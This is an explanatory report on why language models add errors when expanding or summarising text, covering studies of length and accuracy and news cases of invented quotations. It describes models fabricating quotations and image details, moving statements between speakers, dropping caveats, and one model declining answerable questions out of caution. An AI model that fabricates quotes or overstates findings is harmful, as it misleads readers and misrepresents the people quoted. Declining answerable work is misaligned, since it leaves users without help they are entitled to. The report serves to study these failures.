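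The share of claims that were supported fell from about 94.5% in 100-word biographies to 92.2% at 200 words and 90.5% at 500. In the descriptions, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

Errors per text rise more sharply than these declines suggest, because longer texts also contain more claims. At one claim per 10 words, the 100-word biographies would average about one error for every two texts, and the 500-word biographies nearly five errors each. The added text is also less reliable than the average suggests. If the first 100 words of a 500-word biography are as reliable as a 100-word biography, about 10.5% of the claims in the other 400 words must be wrong to bring the average down to 90.5%, which is nearly twice the error rate of the short version.

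GPT-4o had no source text in these tests. It wrote from memory and BAFE checked whether its claims were true, so the results concern factuality and only indirectly faithfulness. Applying them to expansion is an inference. The effect there could be larger, because GPT-4o presumably knew enough about most of its subjects to write far more than 100 words, whereas a model working from a brief about a school gym runs out of material almost at once. It could also be smaller, since the brief gives the model some facts that it only has to copy.

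### Three possible causes

Errors might breed further errors, because a model that has written a wrong date continues from the wrong date. Zhao and colleagues looked for this by marking each claim in a biography 1 if it was wrong and 0 if it was right. They then calculated how well the marks predict those k claims later:

rₖ = Σ(xₜ − x̄)(xₜ₊ₖ − x̄) / Σ(xₜ − x̄)²

Here xₜ is the mark for claim t and x̄ is the average mark in that biography. A value of zero means that an error in one claim makes an error k claims later neither more nor less likely. The value was about 0.1 for neighbouring claims and close to zero for claims further apart.

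Because errors were rare in these texts, even a value of 0.1 makes a noticeable difference. If 9.5% of claims are wrong, it means that about 19% of claims that follow an error are also wrong, compared with about 9% of those that follow a correct claim. But neighbouring claims may go wrong together simply because they concern the same obscure episode. To find out whether one error causes the next, the researchers altered the first sentence of each biography and let GPT-4o continue from there. For example, they changed Harrison Ford's date of birth from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943.

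| First sentence | Supported claims in the first sentence | In the second sentence | In all sentences after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| As GPT-4o wrote it | 97.1% | 92.0% | 90.8% |
| Altered | 83.0% | 91.5% | 91.2% |

The false statement did almost no damage to the rest of the text, but this was a mild test because little in an actor's career depends on the exact date of birth. A biography that began by calling Ford a surgeon might contain many more errors.

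In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) argues that propagation matters more than this. In open models from the Qwen3 family, an unsupported claim made the next one between 1.08 and 1.71 times as likely to be unsupported, and the ratio rose with model size. These ratios are no larger than the doubling in GPT-4o's biographies, so the two studies disagree mainly about the cause. Chakrabarti's best evidence is an intervention in which, after a first error, a program used a stronger model's probabilities to adjust the weaker model's choice of words. This cut unsupported claims in the rest of the response by 35% to 74%, though it may have worked partly by passing on some of the stronger model's knowledge.

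Chakrabarti also found a steeper decline than Zhao and colleagues did. On a test built from biographies, about 14% of Qwen3-32B's claims lacked support at the start of a response, and the estimated rate was more than three times as high by the end.

A model might also lose accuracy just because a lot of text precedes what it is writing. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write 100 to 500 words about a person's early life, then 200 words about their career, and scored only the career section. The share of claims that were supported was 92.50% when the first section was about 100 words long and 92.26% when it was about 400. When the first section covered personal life instead, the share rose slightly as that section grew. A few hundred words is short compared with the book-length text a model can read, but close to the length of a podcast script.

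The researchers therefore favour a third explanation, facts exhaustion, in which a model uses its most reliable knowledge first and then has to fall back on details it is less sure of. To test this, they had GPT-4o write one 400-word text on a person's early life and another on the same person's career, then compared these with two 400-word texts that each gave 200 words to both topics, in opposite orders. Both conditions produced 400 words per topic, but the model could repeat its best-known facts across the two mixed texts, whereas it had to keep finding new ones for a single-topic text. The supported share was 86.02% for the single-topic texts and 88.27% for the mixed ones. Across three pairs of topics, the gap ranged from 2.25 to 2.86 percentage points.

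This is good evidence that stretching one topic lowers accuracy, but it is indirect, because outsiders can't see which facts GPT-4o knew. One of the paper's examples fits the explanation poorly. In a 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, GPT-4o wrote that he became chief justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court in February 2010. In the 200-word version, it wrongly gave the year as 2009. The model hadn't run out of facts, since it had given the right date in the shorter text.

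Accuracy can also fall when the request specifies which facts the answer needs. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) compared single questions with longer ones that asked for several facts together. Accuracy in the long answers was 51.3% for the first fact requested and 30.1% for the fifth, and almost all the models did better when they answered the questions separately. The prompts did not require padding, so having to supply many facts at once seems to reduce accuracy by itself.

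### Where errors fall in long summaries

When a model does have a source text, mistakes tend to cluster near the end of a long output. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, had four models summarise documents of about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The long summaries ran to as much as 30% of the document's length. A program scored how well the document supported the claims in each fifth of a summary, with 1 as the best score. Two of the models behaved very differently on Wikipedia articles:

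| Model and document length | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 3,000 tokens | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8,000 tokens | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Mistral 7B, 3,000 tokens | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Mistral 7B, 8,000 tokens | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

Llama's decline was typical, and it also appeared with scientific papers and government reports. Mistral was the exception. Human-written summaries of news articles became less faithful in the middle but recovered towards the end, so summaries don't have to end weakly.

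*From Single to Multi* (Belem, Maekawa and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern when five larger models, including GPT-4o, summarised sets of documents as bullet points. Later points were less accurate than earlier ones, apart from the first three, where the models often made broad opening statements.

Running out of facts can't easily explain these errors, because a document more than three times as long as its summary still contains plenty of unused facts. Yang and colleagues point to attention, which determines how much weight a model gives to each earlier token when it chooses the next one. As their summaries grew, most of the models gave more weight to their own output and less to the document, but Mistral did not. This is only a correlation among a few small models. Still, a remedy that fits the explanation helped Llama, whose score for the last fifth rose from 0.64 to 0.75 when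 it summarised the document in chunks and then merged the results.

GPT-4o's accuracy held up after several hundred words in Zhao and colleagues' test, but the test didn't give it a source document. If hallucination increases because models attend less to the source as their output grows, expanding a short source is particularly risky. By the end of a 900-word script, a 150-word brief makes up only a seventh of the combined text.

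### Giving a model less to work with

A longer text usually needs more material, so it is hard to tell whether errors come from the length or from a lack of material. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) used image descriptions to separate these two causes. They had three vision-language models, which take images as well as text, describe 500 photographs. When the models mentioned objects that weren't in a photograph, they tended to do so late in the description.

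The researchers then cropped the photographs to about a third of their area, and the invented objects appeared earlier. They also appeared earlier when the researchers kept the whole photograph but put two sentences describing it in the prompt and asked for other details. Adding more sentences to the prompt moved the inventions earlier still. In each case the model had fewer real objects left to mention. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the pressure to give a complete description causes errors that people had blamed on length. They measured how far into a description an invented object appeared, so the results don't show whether the total number of inventions rose.

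When the researchers tried five different prompts on each photograph, about 70% of the invented objects appeared in more than one of the five descriptions. An editor who runs a request several times and keeps only the details that recur could therefore keep many invented ones.

These were small models and the sources were pictures. A medical study is closer to expansion. In *From Generation to Collaboration*, Luo, Harandizadeh and colleagues (2026) had four models rewrite 163 doctors' replies to patients after prostate surgery. The replies averaged 66 words. The models were told to make each reply more empathetic and keep its meaning, but were not asked to make it longer. Even so, the rewrites contained 28% to 53% more medical facts than the originals.

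The models added proportionally more facts when the doctor's original reply was short. For replies under 200 characters, the number of facts rose by 45% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 90% with Qwen3. For replies over 600 characters, the number hardly changed. Some of the added facts followed from what the doctor had written. The original replies, whether short or long, supported at least 90% of the facts in Gemini's versions. With Mistral, the share was 88% for long replies but only 65% for short ones.

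Asking for more empathy had a similar effect to asking for more words. When the prompt asked Gemini for extreme empathy, the share of supported facts fell from 91% to 78%, and the replies contained many more facts. Two urologists reviewed the versions written by Llama 3.1 and flagged 32 of the 163 for possible fabrications or clinical inaccuracies. The most common problem was a recommendation for follow-up care that the doctor hadn't made.

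### Asking for material that isn't there

A user can also ask for something that the source text doesn't contain, such as the history of a building that a brief mentions only by name. Belem and colleagues tested this by giving models sets of news articles or conversations and asking what the documents contained about a subtopic that fitted the general theme but never came up. The prompt told the models to reply "No insights found" if the documents held nothing relevant. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote a summary anyway in up to 79% of cases, and GPT-4o in up to 44%. Llama 3.1 70B did best, declining about 71% of the time with news articles. The models generally declined less often when given more documents.

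Some of those summaries may have contained real but irrelevant material. The researchers read more than 700 points from summaries on topics the documents did discuss, and most of the errors they found were vague or off-topic statements. In the news summaries, fabrications made up at most 9% of any model's errors.

These models are all old now, and newer ones can do much better when the prompt lets them say they lack evidence. *EarthRecord* (2026), a set of questions about satellite images, accepts "insufficient evidence" as an answer to any question. On questions where that was the right answer, ten models each gave it in at least 30 of 36 runs. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 gave it in 20, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash in only 5.

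Caution also led OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to answer "insufficient evidence" in 39% of its runs on answerable questions that involved recognising something in an image. In most of those runs, it hadn't viewed an image. It declined 25 of these questions on all three attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of the 25 correctly every time.

Models do much worse when nothing in the prompt suggests that material might be missing. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 by asking questions about images without attaching any. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. With the kind of instructions that often accompany such tests, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. The invented details included car licence plates, expiry dates and medical diagnoses. A request for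 a podcast script resembles this test more than it resembles *EarthRecord*, because a script has no standard place for "insufficient evidence".

Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily help. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six leading models on pictures paired with instructions for a robot. When an instruction named an object that wasn't in the picture, the models declined only 41% of the time. Within OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, higher reasoning effort made the models decline less often across the whole test.

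Training can help, but so far it has also introduced other kinds of errors. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes a method that stopped a model from inventing answers about blank images. However, the model then refused some questions about valid images, and it still sometimes invented answers when given a real image of the right type but not the one the question was about. That last case is the closest to expansion, where the user supplies a real document on the right subject that lacks the needed detail.

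### When longer answers are better

Many studies report that long answers contain more errors, but this correlation doesn't show that length causes them. In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) tested six models on 856 chest X-rays. Answers with hallucinations averaged 1,297 characters, while answers without them averaged 402. But the questions differed in difficulty. A request for a list of possible diagnoses produces a longer answer than a yes-or-no question, and it also leaves more room for speculation.

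Wang and Li compared answers to the same type of question. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen flawed answer is longer than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 means that length doesn't help identify flawed answers. The probability was 0.78 overall and 0.79 for diagnoses, but 0.65 for open-ended reports and 0.45 for yes-or-no questions. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reported that the length of an answer identified errors about as well as some elaborate detection methods, but that result may also depend on the type of question.

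In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), the models that wrote longer answers tended to be more accurate, apparently because they were more capable. Most models wrote far more than the experts, whose answers averaged 536 words, and used the extra length for headings, background and uncontested points of law. However, GPT-5.5 had the second-best score with one of the shortest answers, at about 990 words.

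A moderately long answer also gives a model room to reason. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) sorted each vision model's answers into fifths by length. When the models received all the evidence at once, accuracy rose from 56% in the shortest fifth to 59% in the middle fifth, then fell to 41% in the longest.

For simple factual questions, asking for a shorter answer seems to do little harm. Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025) found in *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* that the core answer made up about 42% of the text that models wrote. A prompt for the minimal answer shortened responses by up to 88% and slightly improved their scores. However, those scores measured word overlap with a reference answer, and an answer can share most of its words with the reference and still get the key fact wrong.

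Asking for a short answer can cause errors when the question contains a falsehood. Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025), in *Phare*, tested 17 models on questions, some of them drawn from satirical websites. One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the party Rassemblement National won the elections. Instructions to answer briefly made 11 of the 17 models significantly worse at resisting misinformation, by up to 20%. The researchers suggest that a short answer leaves too little room to explain why the premise is false.

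A request for expansion can contain a false premise too. If a user asks for a paragraph on how last winter's flood cracked the beam in the school gym, the model needs room to point out that the brief doesn't mention a flood. A strict word limit could lead the model to omit that sentence and give only the invented explanation.

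## How invented quotations arise

News articles and podcast scripts are full of quotations, so a model that is short of material will often add one. Yet a quotation is among the hardest details to infer. A model can often work out what someone probably thinks, which can be enough for an accurate paraphrase, but a quotation must match the person's actual words, and the same view can be worded in many ways.

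Here is how an engineer's advice about the school gym might change between the interview and an expanded article:

| Stage | Wording |
|---|---|
| Dana Price, engineer, to the reporter | "I wouldn't want my own kids under that beam till somebody's had it down." |
| Published brief | Engineer Dana Price advised the school to keep the gym closed until builders repair the beam. |
| Expanded article | "Pupil safety has to come first," Price said. "The gym must stay closed until builders repair the beam." |

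The first sentence of the invented quotation is a fair guess at Price's reasons, and the second is the brief's paraphrase with quotation marks around it. Price might well agree with the statement if an editor asked, but never said it.

Suppose that in giving this advice, Price had ten independent choices between two equally likely wordings, such as "shut" and "closed". That makes 1,024 possible sentences, so a model that knew Price's opinion exactly would have about a 0.1% chance of writing the right one. Identifying the wording takes ten bits of information, and the paraphrase provides none of them. A model can reproduce a quotation it has memorised, such as a famous line from a president's speech.

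Invented quotations get into print by at least three routes:

- **A summary becomes speech.** A model condenses an interview or a report, and then either the model or the writer puts quotation marks around part of the summary.
- **The model can't open the source.** A user asks about a web page or a video that the model can't read, and it writes what the source probably contains.
- **The genre calls for a quotation.** A user asks for a news article without supplying any quotations, and the model writes some because news articles usually have them.

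When a model turns a summary of what someone said into a direct quotation, an editor can correct it by going back to the person's original words. That may not be possible when the model added the quotation only because the genre called for one, since there may be no original statement.

### When a summary becomes speech

On 14 April 2026, The New York Times published an invented quotation in which Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservative Party, attacked party members who had defected to the governing Liberals. *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting* (Cyca, 2026) reports that the article quoted him as calling them "turncoats" who should "resign their seats tonight and run in a by-election tomorrow". On 1 May the newspaper replaced this with a real line from one of his speeches, that "constituents should be able to petition to throw them out". The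 invented version was livelier, and it turned his proposal to give voters a new power into a demand for immediate resignations.

The editors' note, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduces on his weblog, describes the remark as a "summary of his views about Canadian politics that A.I. rendered as a quotation". A Times spokesperson told The Walrus, which published Cyca's article, that the reporter had used an AI tool to find Poilievre's latest public remarks. The tool returned links to a video of a speech and "purported transcribed quotes" from it. By this account, the tool presented the summary as Poilievre's own words and the reporter copied it.

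It is harder to tell who added the quotation marks in the case of Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor of the Dutch newspaper NRC who later ran the Irish division of its publisher, Mediahuis. He wrote a newsletter about journalism, and some of the posts also appeared in Mediahuis newspapers. Menno van den Bos, a freelance reporter, found fabricated quotations in 15 of the newsletter's 53 posts, according to CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026). NRC reported that some quotations did not appear in the articles and studies Vandermeersch cited. Seven of the people quoted confirmed they had never made the statements, as Desmarais notes in *Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes* (2026). Mediahuis suspended Vandermeersch in March 2026.

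In an apology headed *I am admitting my mistake*, Vandermeersch described summarising reports with tools such as ChatGPT and working from the summaries. He wrote that he had put words into people's mouths "when I should have presented them as paraphrases", which suggests he turned the summaries into quotations himself. But he also blamed hallucinations and wrote that language models produce "irresistible quotes", which suggests the tools had already put the words in quotation marks. The Irish Times' *Peter Vandermeersch controversy illustrates AI challenge more vividly than anything he wrote* (2026) points out that the difference affects how much blame he deserves. In both cases the writer has failed to verify a quotation, but one who turns a summary into direct speech has also broken a basic rule of journalism.

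Vandermeersch quoted Emily Bell, a professor at Columbia University, as saying that the next frontier of journalism was "not immersive technology, but immersive understanding". Bell denies that this was a paraphrase. She searched for anything similar she might have said and found nothing. Vandermeersch also attributed quotations from a CJR issue on the future of journalism to eight people, but according to CJR none of those people appeared in it, so a faithful summary of the issue could not have contained their views. The tool probably invented the content of these quotations as well as the wording, or took the content from somewhere else.

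A model can also alter a genuine quotation while editing the text around it. Steven Rosenbaum published a book called *The Future of Truth* in May 2026, then learned that 26 of its quotations did not hold up when checked. In *I wrote The Future of Truth*, Rosenbaum (2026) describes using AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine language, and believes that it "fixed" some quotations. This could explain a quotation with a few altered words, but it does not explain well a passage in which the technology journalist Kara Swisher supposedly compared language models to a mirror. Swisher replied that she "never said that", according to the Miami Herald.

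### When the model can't open the source

Scott Shambaugh suspected this route when he read an article about himself in the technology publication Ars Technica. Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python plotting library. On 12 February 2026, he published a blog post saying that an AI agent had attacked him online after he rejected its code. Ars Technica covered the story the next day and attributed several statements to his blog, including a warning that false content about a person can "become part of a persistent public record".

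Shambaugh replied in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a follow-up to the original post, that he had never written the words reporters had attributed to him. His blog blocks AI tools from collecting its text. He guessed that the reporters had asked ChatGPT or a similar tool for quotations, and that the tool had made up plausible ones when it couldn't open the page.

Ars Technica withdrew the article, probably on the same Friday. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* gives that date, and a comment under Shambaugh's post quotes a staff member announcing the removal in the publication's forum that afternoon. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* dates the removal two days later. On Sunday the editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, confirmed in a note that an AI tool had generated the quotations, but he did not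 explain how they got into the article.

Benj Edwards, one of its two authors, soon released a statement, quoted in Pixel Envy's *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes*. He wrote that he had tried to extract exact passages from Shambaugh's post with an experimental tool built on Anthropic's Claude Code. The tool refused because the post described harassment, so he pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. He had a fever at the time and "inadvertently ended up with a paraphrased version of Shambaugh's words", according to Dupré in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*.

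If Edwards is right, ChatGPT had the post, so the blocked page did not cause the error. This would be another case of a paraphrase presented as a quotation even though the exact words were available. Edwards's account deserves more weight than Shambaugh's guess because he was describing his own actions. It is unclear whether ChatGPT put the paraphrase in quotation marks or Edwards mistook it for a quotation.

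Models sometimes describe material they haven't received. In May 2025, Willison gave GPT-4.1 mini a file with one blank white page and one blank black page. The model described a red maple leaf and the silhouette of a cat. The larger GPT-4.1 correctly reported that both pages were blank. Later tests by Asadi and colleagues, in which models described images that nobody had attached, show that larger models have the problem too. Both tests used images, but when a web page fails to load, the chatbot's software may return an error message that the model can pass on. The risk therefore depends on the product as well as the model.

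The Poilievre quotation might have arisen this way too. The Times has not revealed which tool was used. The tool found a video, but the spokesperson's statement doesn't establish that it had a transcript. Without one, it could have written an attack typical of Poilievre from news coverage or from what the model learned in training.

### When the genre calls for a quotation

In 2024, Aaron Pelczar resigned from the Cody Enterprise, a Wyoming newspaper, after Baker, a reporter at the nearby Powell Tribune, confronted him about quotations in his stories. Baker had become suspicious of a game warden's quotation and started phoning the people in the stories. According to Poynter, Pelczar had quoted at least seven of them without ever interviewing them. They found the quotations innocuous and plausible. Baker reports in *After getting caught fabricating quotes, Cody reporter resigns* that Pelczar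 conceded that an AI tool he used to help write articles might have made up the quotations.

If a reporter has not interviewed someone, a model usually has no transcript to summarise. But a model that has learned from many crime stories can still write what a deputy district attorney tends to say in one. This explanation is an inference from the results, because Pelczar admitted only that the tool might have been responsible.

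In May 2026, the Danish newspaper Berlingske published two kinds of false quotation in an article about a report by the country's economic advisers on protecting drinking water. According to B.T.'s *Berlingske-ansat vender tilbage til arbejde efter opdigtede citater* (2026), the article quoted the advisers as writing that water treatment would have to become very cheap before it was preferable to a ban. The real sentence was almost the same but noted that both estimates were uncertain. A model seems to have condensed the sentence and kept the quotation marks.

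The article also quoted three professors. A journalist at another newspaper, Information, could find no trace of two of them. The third existed but worked at a different university and had not spoken to Berlingske. Berlingske's editor acknowledged that its own journalist had broken the newspaper's rules, which forbid AI to write articles and require a person to work through its output. News stories about technical reports usually include comments from outside experts, so a model could have added the professors to fit that pattern. Both explanations are guesses without the journalist's prompts.

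Techdirt reported in June 2026 that the website News-USA Today had quoted five non-existent employees of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, within two months. The names appeared in stories on subjects as varied as a police search and a missing traveller. This pattern fits a system that adds an expert whenever a story seems to need one, though nobody has confirmed how the site produces its articles.

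### Why the cases can't give a rate

These cases show how models come to invent quotations, but not how often they do it, because the public learns only about the errors someone discovers. Tobitt (2026), in *AI journalism mistakes*, keeps a running list of the main known incidents and asks readers to send in missing ones. Fifty cases on such a list would imply a true total of 100 if people discovered half of all cases, and 5,000 if they discovered 1%.

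Some false quotations are much easier to discover than others. Shambaugh knew at once that the words in Ars Technica weren't his, but a private citizen may never see the article that misquotes them. A New York Times reporter first contacted Rosenbaum about a quotation from an unnamed researcher at DARPA, a US military research agency. No one can come forward to deny an anonymous quotation. The Poilievre error came to light because a reader looked through his March speeches and asked the reporter on social media where the line came from. The Times corrected it 16 days later.

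A review of everything one writer has published comes closer to measuring an error rate, but it usually happens because the writer is already under suspicion. The results also vary. Van den Bos found false quotations in 28% of Vandermeersch's posts. An outside consultant who checked the Berlingske journalist's other articles since the start of the year found no more errors of that kind, and Ars Technica found none in its review of recent work. None of these reviews counted how many quotations the AI tools had produced, so they can't show how reliable the tools were.

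The cases may even misrepresent how common each route is. Most of what is known about the causes comes from the writers, who have a reason to blame the software. CJR allows for this by describing Vandermeersch's quotations as "AI-generated, or otherwise fabricated".

### Who is responsible

Most of the writers have accepted responsibility. Edwards did so in full, and Rosenbaum writes that he should have caught the errors. The case for holding writers responsible is that they know whether an interview took place and can usually check a quotation from a document by searching for it. Mediahuis already required its journalists to make sure that direct quotations were the words actually spoken. Its chief executive, Gert Ysebaert, called human oversight essential in a statement quoted in The Journal's *Mediahuis suspends senior journalist for using fabricated quotes produced by AI*. Nor can a fault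 in the software excuse Vandermeersch, who had known for months that some of his quotations were false and left them uncorrected.

Editors and employers can share responsibility for invented quotations. Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre* asks why a newspaper with the Times's resources did not have an editor double-check the quotations. Cyca argues that newsrooms should treat irresponsible use of AI as seriously as any other fabrication. She contrasts the Times's mildly worded correction with cases of freelancers who lost work for misusing AI.

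Others blame the tools, and the Poilievre case is a good argument for their view. The reporter asked for recent remarks, and the tool returned a summary falsely labelled as a transcript. Rosenbaum asks whether hallucinations are part of the business model of companies that prefer charming answers to true ones, but he offers no evidence of what the companies intend.

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that the law should treat an AI agent as an agent of whoever deploys it. Willison quotes their comments on a German ruling that held Google liable for errors in the AI summaries it shows with search results. They point out that a company would be liable if it hired people to write inaccurate summaries. Google both built and deployed its system, but a newspaper that publishes a chatbot's work could also count as the deployer, so the same principle might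 leave much of the liability with the newspaper.

Writers should check quotations, but checking by eye is a weak safeguard. Rosenbaum's book went through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes. Editing caught obvious errors, such as dead links, but some invented quotations survived because they read well. Toolmakers could help by putting quotation marks only around words that a program has matched exactly to the source, and by telling the user when a page won't open. Such safeguards matter even more for products like The Washington Post's AI-made podcasts, where there may be no writer to compare the script with the article before people hear it. The Irish Times reports Bell's point that false quotations are often impossible to remove once they are online. Search tools can then present them as real.

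## How attributions, context and caveats go wrong

A model can misreport people without putting anything in quotation marks. It can do so in at least four ways, each of which takes only a few words. These examples are invented:

| What goes wrong | Source text | Rewritten text |
|---|---|---|
| A statement moves to the wrong speaker | Head teacher Joan Marsh closed the gym after engineer Dana Price said the beam was unsafe. | Head teacher Joan Marsh closed the gym and said the beam was unsafe. |
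| An opinion becomes the text's own assertion | Marsh said the council had been slow to respond. | The council was slow to respond. |
| The model adds a motive, background or significance | The council will pay for the repair. | The council, under pressure from worried parents, will pay for the repair. |
| A qualification disappears | Price said the crack may have been there for years. | Price said the crack had been there for years. |

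Chatbots make all of these errors when they answer questions about the news. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters rated 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. In one answer, ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with calling a minerals deal "balanced and fair", although the article it cited correctly attributed the words to Ukraine's economy minister. Gemini credited the Belgian broadcaster VRT with the view that the AI revolution would not have happened without Nvidia, but VRT had been quoting a financial economist.

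Copilot stated as fact a Czech politician's opinion, given in an interview, that NATO membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history. Perplexity wrote that Donald Trump had calculated tariffs with a "politically motivated formula", a description that appeared in neither of the articles it cited.

The journalists found significant problems with separating opinion from fact in 6% of answers. In 6% of the answers that drew on a participating broadcaster's content, the chatbot added a significant value judgement. These rates depend partly on who rated the answers. The rate for confusing opinion with fact ranged from 1% at one broadcaster to 17% at another, and the broadcasters were judging how AI companies treat their own journalism. The chatbots were also answering questions, not expanding a text. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant problems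 separating opinion from fact fell from 12% to 3% in about six months, so this error may be becoming less common.

### Why checking names and figures isn't enough

Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, studied a task closer to reporting. They collected 300 documents about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers. They then asked three tools five questions, which ranged from the main arguments for a ban to the arguments in one court case, with testimony and page numbers.

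The researchers asked each question with 10, 100 and 300 documents, though ChatGPT, running on GPT-5, accepted at most 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro took in all the documents at once, while NotebookLM, another Google product, retrieved relevant passages and cited them. One researcher then checked every answer sentence by sentence.

| Tool | Answers | Answers with a hallucination | Average number of hallucinations in those answers |
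|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 10 | 4 (40%) | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15 | 6 (40%) | 4 |
| NotebookLM | 15 | 2 (13%) | 3 |

(One passage in the paper swaps the counts for ChatGPT and Gemini, but both rates are 40% either way.)

These averages work out to 36 hallucinations. The researchers rated half of them as moderate, meaning clearly false but plausible, and five as alarming. In one of the alarming cases, ChatGPT presented a TikTok ban as American lawmakers' response in kind to Chinese policy, an idea that was not in the document it cited.

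Hagar and colleagues planned to sort the errors with an existing scheme, whose categories include wrong numbers and wrong dates, but almost every error ended up under "miscellaneous". Most were unsupported characterisations or lost attributions. For example, the tools described an article as "written for a general audience" when nothing in it indicated that, and turned a senator's opinion at a hearing into a plain statement about TikTok's dangers. Sometimes they wrote that something "is seen as" a threat without identifying who sees it that way. The paper concludes that models "don't invent facts". This is a little too strong, because several errors involved invented quotations.

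An editor who checks only names and figures will miss most errors of this kind. Suppose the editor underlines every name, date and number in the rewritten sentences about the gym and looks for each one in the source. The source mentions Joan Marsh and the unsafe beam, but this check doesn't test whether Marsh called the beam unsafe. "Under pressure from worried parents" contains no name or number to underline, and neither does a sentence that has lost its "may". To catch these errors, the editor has to check who made each claim, how sure they were and whether the source gives the stated reason. Such checking is slow, and some of the journalists in the EBU and BBC study reported that a single answer could take hours.

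The TikTok study acknowledges that it is too small to give reliable error rates. It covers a single topic, and NotebookLM's advantage over Gemini rests on four answers, which could be chance. The study is still useful evidence about the kinds of error to expect, and it shows that models add unsupported interpretation even when they have plenty of material. A model that has to turn a 150-word brief into a 900-word script has much more space to fill, so it may well add more.

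### When the model drops a caveat

If the source states a limit and the model leaves it out, an editor can find the error by comparing the model's text with the source. For example, ChatGPT told a user that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, or about 11%. It copied both counts correctly from the source it cited, but left out that researchers had enough information to investigate only 29 of the 219 events in detail. According to the source, climate change had intensified 25 of those 29, or 86%.

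Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, made this kind of comparison on a large scale. They collected 4,900 summaries by ten models, based on 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading science and medical journals. They classed a text's conclusions as generalised if they had at least one of these features:

- a claim about a whole category with no quantity attached, such as "parental warmth is protective"
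- the present tense, which extends a result beyond the people studied
- a recommendation to do something.

One abstract reported that either of two weekly doses of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It left out the doses, the duration and the placebo, and added a safety claim that wasn't in the original conclusion.

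Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20% had generalised conclusions. The summaries had them much more often:

| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request that also forbade inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies made most of them worse. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that this may resemble what happens when people try not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test this. The three Claude models in the study were the exception, and none of them differed significantly from the original abstracts.

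The researchers also compared the models' summaries of full articles with summaries that experts wrote for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this doesn't mean the models generalised nearly five times as often.

Under this strict test, a model failed if it changed the finding that coffee "did not result in" significantly more irregular heartbeats of a certain type to the claim that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. Many readers would accept that change, and the study did not assess whether the broader claims were justified. Its figures therefore measure faithfulness to the source text, and they include harmless changes of tense as well as serious omissions such as those in the dulaglutide summary.

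Newer models still change how certain a finding sounds. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had models rewrite 397 single-sentence scientific findings as if for The New York Times. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged which version expressed more certainty. Gemini 3.5 Flash made the finding sound more certain in 50% of cases and less certain in 20%. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 32% and 24%. GPT-5.4 made the finding sound less certain more often (31% of cases) than more certain (15%).

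The news format seems to contribute to changes in certainty. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the certainty of 48% of findings when it paraphrased them and 75% when it wrote them up as news, where it tended to use stronger verbs such as "discovered". Human journalists apparently change the certainty less often. The same judge found a change in 24% of their news sentences about these findings, although they may have had other information and other aims.

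Repeated rewriting can make the problem worse. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, 20% sounded more certain than the original after one round and 40% after five. A newsroom that uses a model to draft an article, shorten it and then turn it into a script may lose caveats in the same way.

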